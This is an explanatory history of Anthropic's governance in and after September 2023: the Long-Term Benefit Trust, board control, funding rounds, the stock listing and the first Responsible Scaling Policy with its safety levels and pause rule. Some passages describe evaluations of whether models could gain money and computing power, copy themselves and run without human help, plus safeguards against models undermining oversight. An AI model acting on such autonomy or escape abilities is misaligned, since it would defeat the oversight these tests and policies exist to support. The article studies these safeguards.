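# Anthropic in September 2023: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the first Responsible Scaling Policy and the Amazon deal

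## Anthropic before September 2023

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it from the start as a company for making AI safe. Within a week in September 2023, Anthropic described a trust that would eventually elect most of its directors, published a policy tying the training and release of stronger models to safety measures, and agreed to an investment by Amazon of up to $4 billion. The trust and the policy were promises about how Anthropic would act if safety and profit conflicted, and Amazon's investment made such a conflict more likely.

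### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, left the company in December 2020, according to Confino's *What is Anthropic?* (2023). By June 2021 at least nine more OpenAI employees had joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, names seven of these people as founders: the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026) points out that the list omits Mann, whom the company still considers it fair to call a co-founder.

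Dario Amodei has explained the departure in much the same way for years. In a July 2023 interview in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group of colleagues who believed that language models would keep improving almost indefinitely as developers put more computing power into them. They also believed that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed work of its own. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he added that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the first idea but, in his group's view, did not take the second seriously enough.

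Other accounts put more weight on power and personality. Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reports that Amodei ran the GPT-3 project with 50 to 60% of OpenAI's computing power, yet did not decide when the company released models, whom it employed or how it presented itself. Amodei told him that those were "not things that you control just by training the models". Some people at OpenAI saw the concern with safety as a way to control the company. Summarising the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, The Decoder describes a fight over the language-model projects in which Amodei tried to limit the influence of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, and repeatedly felt sidelined.

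These accounts are more compatible than they may seem. A dispute about safety at an AI company soon becomes a dispute about who gets to decide whether to release a model. Amodei's group had lost that dispute, so their early interest in how their own company would make such decisions is unsurprising.

By the summer of 2023 Anthropic's main product was Claude 2, available as a chatbot and as a model that businesses could build into their own software. The Decoder rated it about level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but with roughly six times the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Claude 2's window held 100,000 tokens (word fragments), which Amodei put at about 75,000 words, or a short book. OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 in March.

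Anthropic trained Claude with its own method, constitutional AI. It wrote down a set of principles, had one copy of the model check another copy's answers against them, and trained on the resulting criticism. Most chatbot makers instead paid people to rate a model's answers and trained the model towards the answers those people preferred. According to Amodei, Anthropic also held back the first Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay hurt the company commercially. The trust and the policy would later have to protect decisions like this one.

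### Stockholders, directors and votes

A corporation's stockholders elect its board of directors. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Anthropic described this structure in its September 2023 account of the trust and emphasised that only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for neglecting their legal duties. Directors are also often paid partly in stock. Customers, neighbours and the general public have no comparable power over the board, so every ordinary form of accountability pushes directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

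Not every stockholder has a vote, however. A company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, can create classes of stock with different rights. Holders of one class may vote on everything, holders of another may fill a particular board seat, and holders of a third may have a claim on the company's value but no vote. Non-voting stock lets a company raise money without giving the investor a say in its decisions, and it gives each voting share a larger fraction of the votes. If 20 of a company's 100 equal shares are non-voting, someone with 40 voting shares owns 40% of the company but casts half of the votes.

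Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an article by lawyers who helped design the trust. Four were filled that September, two of them by Dario and Daniela Amodei. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, had joined in May, when her firm led an investment round, according to Anthropic's announcement. The fourth director was Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The trust was to fill the fifth seat using a special class of shares called Class T stock.

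Two of the four directors ran the company, and one came from an investor. Muehlhauser was the closest to an outsider, but he was connected to the Amodeis through Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is Daniela Amodei's husband and, according to an account in To Vima, lived in the same San Francisco group house as both Amodeis in 2016.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose in its certificate of incorporation. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

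If the board of an ordinary corporation held back a finished model for six months of safety testing, the directors would have to defend the delay as good for stockholders in the long run. They often could, since a disaster is bad for business. The directors of a public benefit corporation may give public safety as a reason in itself.

The same law places few limits on a board that prefers to release the model at once. Directors meet their duty to balance if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not make a choice that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board could defend either choice under that standard. If a board gives too little weight to humanity's interests, only stockholders, who have a financial stake in the company, can sue over the balancing duty. In a private company, they must together hold at least 2% of the shares to do so.

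Anthropic conceded most of this in 2023. It wrote that the legal form allowed its directors to consider the public interest but did not change their incentives or make them accountable to anyone except stockholders. It gave this as its reason for creating the trust.

A public benefit corporation also has to disclose less than a charity. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic does not have to file the yearly public documents that American nonprofits send to the tax authorities. Its certificates are available because the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman requested them from Delaware. They show that in 2021 the company's purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that the wording about long-term benefit came later. The change looks harmless, and the newer wording arguably suits a safety company better, but it shows that a board and its stockholders can rewrite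 the purpose that the directors are supposed to serve.

### The money, round by round

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, a $124 million Series A, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on AI risk, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

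The Series B was far larger, at $580 million. Anthropic announced it on 29 April 2022, when the company had about 40 employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Anthropic also listed his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the investors, alongside Tallinn and others.

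Most of that round seems to have come from FTX itself. Kantrowitz gives the exchange's reported investment as $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic, which would value the company at about $3.7 billion. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had seen enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him only non-voting shares. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 amid a fraud for which Bankman-Fried later went to prison, and its Anthropic stake became one of the assets for repaying customers. If the shares had carried votes, the managers of the bankrupt exchange would have gained a say in who ran Anthropic. By February 2024 the stake had shrunk to 7.84%, The Block reported, presumably because Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors.

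Google invested $300 million in late 2022, for a stake that Confino puts at about 10%. Nobody reported the deal at the time. Its terms became clearer two years later, when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the relationship. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Google's shares as non-voting, with no seat on the board. Google had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, under a side agreement whose first version dates from October 2022. Google also sold Anthropic computing power. The regulator concluded that these arrangements did not give Google material influence over Anthropic.

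Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C in May 2023. Other participants included Google, Salesforce and Zoom's investment arms. Confino cites a valuation of nearly $5 billion. In August the South Korean company SK Telecom invested another $100 million as part of a plan to build language models for the telecoms industry, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Anthropic raises $100 million from South Korea's SK Telecom* (2023).

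These sums add up to $1.554 billion, which agrees with the total of over $1.5 billion in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $100M from SK Telecom to build AI for telecommunications* (2023). The match suggests that FTX's $500 million was part of the Series B rather than additional to it. If the reported figures are right, FTX and Google together supplied $800 million, so slightly more than half of everything Anthropic had raised came from investors without a vote. Anthropic had therefore already sold large stakes without giving up control before Amazon invested.

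### Why it was not enough

The $1.5 billion that Anthropic had raised by August 2023 was a lot for a company two and a half years old, but not much for one that meant to keep training frontier models, the most capable that anyone can build. Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train when he and his colleagues first measured how models improved with scale. They expected the trend to hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. GPT-3 had already cost OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in 2020. At that price, Anthropic's whole Series A would have paid for a handful of training runs, with nothing left for salaries.

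Better methods make training cheaper. Amodei later estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. But developers put the savings into training better models, and he estimated that spending on the best ones rose about tenfold a year.

Anthropic argued that, as a company devoted to safety, it needed to be in this contest because useful safety research requires access to frontier models, and because other developers would copy its precautions only if it was a serious competitor. Commercial success pays for both. The argument has some merit, since some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems. But it has no natural stopping point. It supports each new round of funding as well as the last, and each round brings in investors who expect a return.

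### Where the scaling policy came from

The idea behind the Responsible Scaling Policy came largely from outside the company. Paul Christiano had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI on training models from human preferences. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested models for dangerous abilities. Before the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude, the team checked whether early versions could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and keep running without human help. It concluded that they could not. In December 2023 the team became a separate organisation called METR.

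A test of this kind is of limited use if nobody has decided what a bad result would mean. Christiano and ARC Evals proposed that a developer state in advance which dangerous abilities its present safeguards could handle, test its models regularly as they grew, and stop training or releasing them if their abilities exceeded those limits. Work would resume once the safeguards were adequate. The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a particular test comes out badly. But the developer usually runs the test itself and has a great deal of money at stake in the result.

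Governments had meanwhile begun to ask companies for promises. Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris by July 2023. In the interview with Fortune, he said he advised officials to write rules for the models that would exist in two years rather than the current ones. He also advised them to work on measuring what models can do, because a model may have a million harmless exchanges without revealing a dangerous ability.

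On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for risks including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

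Most of these promises covered only future models more powerful than the best of that summer, and no regulator enforced them. They also did not require a company to stop after an alarming test result, which was the step that mattered most to ARC Evals. The company could report the result and carry on. Anthropic's policy two months later kept the testing and security commitments and added conditions for stopping, on a scale of AI Safety Levels. Christiano, who had helped devise the idea, was by then one of the trust's first five trustees, so he would also help choose the directors who oversaw the policy.

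### September 2023

- **12 September:** Eight more companies sign up to the White House commitments.
- **19 September:** Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust and names its first trustees.
- **19 September:** Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **25 September:** Amazon announces that it will invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.
- **26 September:** ARC Evals publishes its own explanation of responsible scaling policies.

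## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power over the board

Anthropic's case for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) starts from externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. For example, people living downwind of a factory have no say in how much of its smoke they breathe. Anthropic argued in September 2023 that ordinary corporate governance serves such people worse as the externalities grow. It thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, ranging from economic disruption to threats to humanity, and that laws and social norms had not caught up.

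The argument supports giving someone other than stockholders power over the board, but it does not establish who that should be. Anthropic chose five people with no financial interest in the company. How well they can protect the public depends on how they are selected and who can overrule them.

### How the Trust works

The plan dates from 2021, when Anthropic's Series A investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic introduced the finished version with its Series C round in May 2023. It gave the Trust all of the new Class T stock, which has almost no financial value but lets the Trust remove its directors as well as elect them. Anthropic also created a board seat for investors in the Series C and later rounds to fill.

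Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues point out that the directors of a nonprofit hospital are chosen in much the same way. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before electing anyone, but the company apparently cannot veto their choice.

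Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the Trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions, so if they objected, they would have to work through the directors they had elected.

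Anthropic had extreme events in mind and did not expect the trustees to interfere in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust could, for instance, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

### From one seat to three

The Trust's single seat on the five-member board would become two and then three. Anthropic phased in the seats because it wanted time to correct the Trust's experimental design, and because it thought that young companies work best with few people to consult, while checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow.

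The certificate of incorporation scheduled the last increase in the Trust's power for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Tying the Trust's power to fundraising made sense, since investors would probably exert more pressure as they invested more. Amazon's money helped Anthropic reach the total early. The Trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and to a third, and with it a majority, in November 2024.

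### How stockholders could override the trustees

Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to make major changes to the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, they could instead agree on it with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", but neither the company nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be.

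Stein-Perlman (2024) published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could hold either a single vote of all voting stock or separate votes by class. If they voted by class, every class had to reach its threshold. Preferred stock, in the table below, is the kind venture investors usually buy.

| Stock voting | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
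| **Single vote:** all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| **By class:** founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| **By class:** Series A preferred | Majority | 50% |
| **By class:** other voting preferred | Majority | 75% |

Class T and non-voting shares did not count, which excluded Google and Amazon, the investors most likely to worry an outsider. The votes by class required the founders' support, so investors could not use them against the founders and the Trust together. Whether investors could reach 75% or 85% in a single vote depended on how many votes the founders held, which was not public.

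According to Stein-Perlman, changing the Trust's provisions in the certificate also required the approval of at least 75% of the board, which meant four votes on a full board of five. The protection therefore depended on how many seats the Trust had filled. Once it had elected three directors, at least two of them would have to agree to an amendment. If it had elected two, at least one would have to agree. If it had elected only one, the other four directors could pass the amendment without that director.

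### Was the Trust powerless?

In May 2024, before he had the certificate, Stein-Perlman suggested that the Trust might be powerless. Outsiders could not rule out that stockholders could abolish it as soon as it did something they disliked, and trustees who knew this might never act against the stockholders' wishes.

The certificate eased his worries slightly. He found no major problem in it, though he noted that he was not an expert in corporate law. He was still suspicious of a line in the lawyers' article saying that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could "enforce" the Trust, which sounded to him like an easy way to subvert it. A more innocent explanation is that the Trust is a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take the trustees to court. Because a purpose trust has none,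 Delaware law lets its founding document name other people to hold the trustees to their duties.

Stein-Perlman later softened his view. An independent person had told him that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. After trying to work out who owned which shares, he also tentatively called the voting thresholds "super reasonable". But he had not verified the legal point, and he still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement or let someone he trusted read it. Even on the innocent reading, the lawyers named the company and its stockholders as enforcers and mentioned no one who could go to court on the public's behalf if the trustees did too little.

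Anthropic defended the failsafe by arguing that people rarely get a new institution right on the first try. Its lawyers added that stockholders needed some protection against the trustees. This argument has some merit, because five people who choose their own successors can go wrong too. The legal scholar Jesse Fried makes a similar complaint about the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose members could harm the company's owner, Unilever, yet "couldn't easily be removed". Fortune (2026) quotes him and finds the same weakness at OpenAI.

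OpenAI's crisis came two months after Anthropic described the Trust. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who they said had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the firing. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

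OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but still lost. Investors had no failsafe against the directors and did not need one, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Anthropic's employees could do the same. High voting thresholds protect the Trust from a formal attack by stockholders, but not from a staff revolt.

A clause in an earlier certificate gave a more specific reason for doubt. For matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, it required the approval of either the investors' own director or at least 61% of the board. The Trust's majority of three directors out of five would have been only 60%, too few to act alone. Outsiders could not tell whether the list included something as important as replacing the chief executive. loops found that the September 2026 version no longer contained the clause.

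That version gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust, and required the Trust's consent to convert Class T stock into ordinary shares. Any failsafe therefore had to be in the Trust Agreement, which was still secret, as were any further rules for choosing trustees. The Trust also seemed to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have limited its choice of directors.

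The Trust could still elect directors, and nobody found a clause that let investors easily take that right away. But Anthropic had asked the public to trust this safeguard while withholding the document that would show how strong it was.

### A slow start

The trustees were due to elect their first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Stein-Perlman could find no explanation for the delay. By the time of the announcement, two of the five trustees had left, Matheny in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and in June the remaining three had still not replaced either.

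Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, was the Trust's next known choice. In February 2026 the Trust gained the right to elect four directors on a board of seven. By elimination, loops infers that the Trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. On 14 April the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and its directors held a majority for the first time, about 17 months after it could have had one.

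The Trust's majority on the board lasted little more than a month. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors from the Trust and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. The seat was still empty in early October. Nobody outside the company has shown that the vacancy changed a decision, but for months the trustees did not use their power to appoint a majority of the board, which was supposed to distinguish Anthropic from other companies.

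The trustees changed almost completely. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. By October he was no longer listed as a trustee. Those listed were Shah, the only original member left; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant.

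These trustees are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters because the argument for the Trust rested on extreme risks from AI. Trustees can hire advisers, but they must recognise when they need one.

### After the stock market listing

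On 26 October, Anthropic filed to list its shares. Days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the Trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Outsiders had waited more than three years for the trust and founder agreements, which were among the filing's exhibits, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

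Trading began on 19 November. The offering, which Anthropic (2026) closed the next day, covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Financial claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
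| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

The general vote fills the three seats that the Trust does not, so the founders decide those elections whenever most of them agree. If they cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, members of the public cannot decide any seat, even if they buy most of the Class A stock.

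One of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The requirement appears to be a Class E vote by staff on one designated director. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock.

The group that can override the Trust has also changed. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule it. Before the listing, the known ways to do so depended on the founders and the venture investors. The change addresses the fear that profit-seeking investors would dismantle the Trust, but it gives the power to the people whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. Anthropic's staff now have a formal way to overrule the Trust if the founders agree, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision.

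The founders' defenders would reply that these are the right people to hold that power. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their majority protects the company from stockholders who might want faster returns. The arrangement is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Those figures may reassure investors, but they don't measure whether founders make safer decisions.

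Because the Trust controls a majority of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee. This right to notice is modest, but it lets Amodei, the company's president, learn early who will help choose the board that oversees her.

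Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He found no rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

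OpenAI has since gone further, at least on paper. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of its nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, joined that nonprofit's board in September 2026. The Trust has no such power, so trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade Anthropic's directors or replace them.

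## The first Responsible Scaling Policy

The Trust could replace Anthropic's directors, but its rules did not cover when those directors should hold back a model. Anthropic set those conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic's central promise was to pause further training while a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards, a conditional pause that Christiano and ARC Evals had proposed.

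### The safety levels

In the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two main dangers it considered were that people might misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, and that a model might act on its own in ways its makers did not intend. The policy did not cover misinformation, bias or slower harms to society.

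Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required containment measures for training and storing a model, and deployment measures before anyone could use it, including Anthropic's own staff. Higher levels added to the requirements of lower ones.

| Level | Capabilities | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
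| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests, automated misuse detection |
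| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | Security that would probably stop criminals and make theft expensive for states; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Attempts by leading experts to get catastrophic help from the model, all of which must fail; monitoring of internal use; fast repairs |
| ASL-4 (early guess) | The main source of risk in an area such as cyberattacks, survival and self-copying in the real world, or a massive boost to AI research | Security that makes theft prohibitively costly even for states | Positive evidence that the model will not undermine safeguards; outside audits |

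Anthropic classified Claude 2 as ASL-2. The model could give information relevant to a catastrophe, but usually only what people could also find with a search engine. When it went further, it was too unreliable to add much danger. Anthropic thought that competitors' best models probably belonged at the same level, and that the next generation might reach ASL-3.

Under the policy, Anthropic judged a model by its underlying abilities, ignoring any training to refuse harmful requests, because a thief could almost certainly undo that training for less than 1% of the model's original training cost. Anthropic measured the danger a model added against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. This baseline excluded other companies' language models, so Anthropic could not justify a dangerous model of its own by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic loosened this rule in 2026.

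ASL-4 was only a sketch because nobody had built a model at that level. Anthropic promised to define each level before it trained models of the level below, an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore had to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

### The testing rule

A developer can improve a model by using more computing power or by finding better training methods. Effective compute combines the two. If a new method achieves with one unit of computation what used to take two, effective compute has doubled.

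Anthropic promised to test for warning signs of the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a finished model more capable. It aimed to choose warning signs that would appear at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous.

Suppose a model at effective compute C falls just short of triggering a warning. The warning level is barely above C, and the danger point is barely above 6C. The next test comes at 4C, where the model triggers the warning. Effective compute can still grow by half before it reaches 6C, which gives the testers time to finish. If the computing power stays constant, going from 4C to 6C takes two-thirds as long as going from C to 4C. With a threefold margin instead of a sixfold one, the model could have become dangerous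 just above 3C, before anyone tested it again.

The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on knowing where the danger point is. The testers had to set the warning threshold sixfold below the abilities of a model that did not exist yet.

Anthropic's most precise scoring rule was for autonomy. It chose tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the warning if it passed at least half of the tasks. With the policy's five sample tasks, a model could trigger the warning by succeeding once on each of three tasks, even if it failed its other 47 attempts. Anthropic set the threshold this low because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could do much better with little further work. It had published no comparable rule for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and was still working out with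 outside experts what to measure.

### After a warning

If a model triggered a warning and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate.

If the investigation showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers but expected to keep serving most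 existing ones.

*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It also said that Anthropic was adopting the policy without waiting for competitors.

Several other promises supported the pause. Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training, and would keep supplying its existing models in the meantime. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the Trust every quarter on any failures to carry out the policy. Co-founder Sam McCandlish held this post for the first year, and fellow co-founder Jared Kaplan succeeded him. Anthropic also had to bind distribution partners such as Amazon by contract to the same or similar safety measures.

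Changes to the policy needed the board's approval. The board had to consult the Trust first but did not need the trustees' agreement. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It described one situation that might justify loosening the rules substantially: an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and explain itself to the public as far as it could.

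In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale. The comparison is too favorable to the policy, because outside regulators decide whether an airliner may carry passengers. Anthropic took advice from ARC Evals, but Anthropic itself chose the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the rules.

### The argument over the policy

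In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, argued in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023) that a call to pause is incomplete unless it says when work may resume. He also thought conditional promises would be easier to obtain.

Simeon Campos, who led the French nonprofit SaferAI, disagreed in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He objected that the name implied that scaling could continue responsibly, and he thought the framework understated the dangers.

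Christiano, then a trustee, conceded to the critics in *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023) that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk more than even a very good company policy. But such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, so he did not want it to be the only option. He thought the early version of Anthropic's policy already helped, because it made work on safeguards urgent and made a pause more likely if that work fell behind.

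Campos's more technical objection was that Anthropic's method departed from established risk management, in which a company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. Anthropic had instead used words such as "substantially" and "unlikely" without numbers.

In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put figures on a similar complaint when it compared the policy with guidance the British government had published in October 2023. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic's early guess that a model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that the yearly chance of a biological attack killing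 more than 1,000 people was already above 1% without AI. The most tolerant limit they found in other industries for an accident of that size was 0.01% a year. On their reading, Anthropic would not treat a model as ASL-4 until it was about 100 times more dangerous than that limit allowed. The threshold would also rise if biological attacks became more likely for other reasons, so AI could become more dangerous without crossing it.

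Anthropic had partly answered this in the policy by acknowledging that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic, which abilities mattered and how much extra risk was too much. A precise probability might therefore be little more than a guess. Anthropic also stated that the ASL-4 threshold was provisional, so the calculation was a criticism of a placeholder. But vague wording involves guesswork too, and it lets a company decide what "substantially" means after seeing the test results. Campos and the institute had the stronger argument, even if nobody could have supplied reliable numbers in 2023.

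The institute also wanted Anthropic to alert governments when a model crossed a threshold, and to have outsiders verify test results starting at ASL-3 rather than ASL-4. It still called the policy a "compelling and brave first step" and urged other companies to copy the promise to pause.

Christiano expected voluntary policies to make good regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations about them otherwise. Some people feared that the policies would instead give governments an excuse not to regulate. Events have mostly supported Christiano. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

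### What became of the promises

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, after its first review of how well it had followed version 1.0. On its policy updates page, Anthropic admitted four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step, out of some tests.
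- It did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin.

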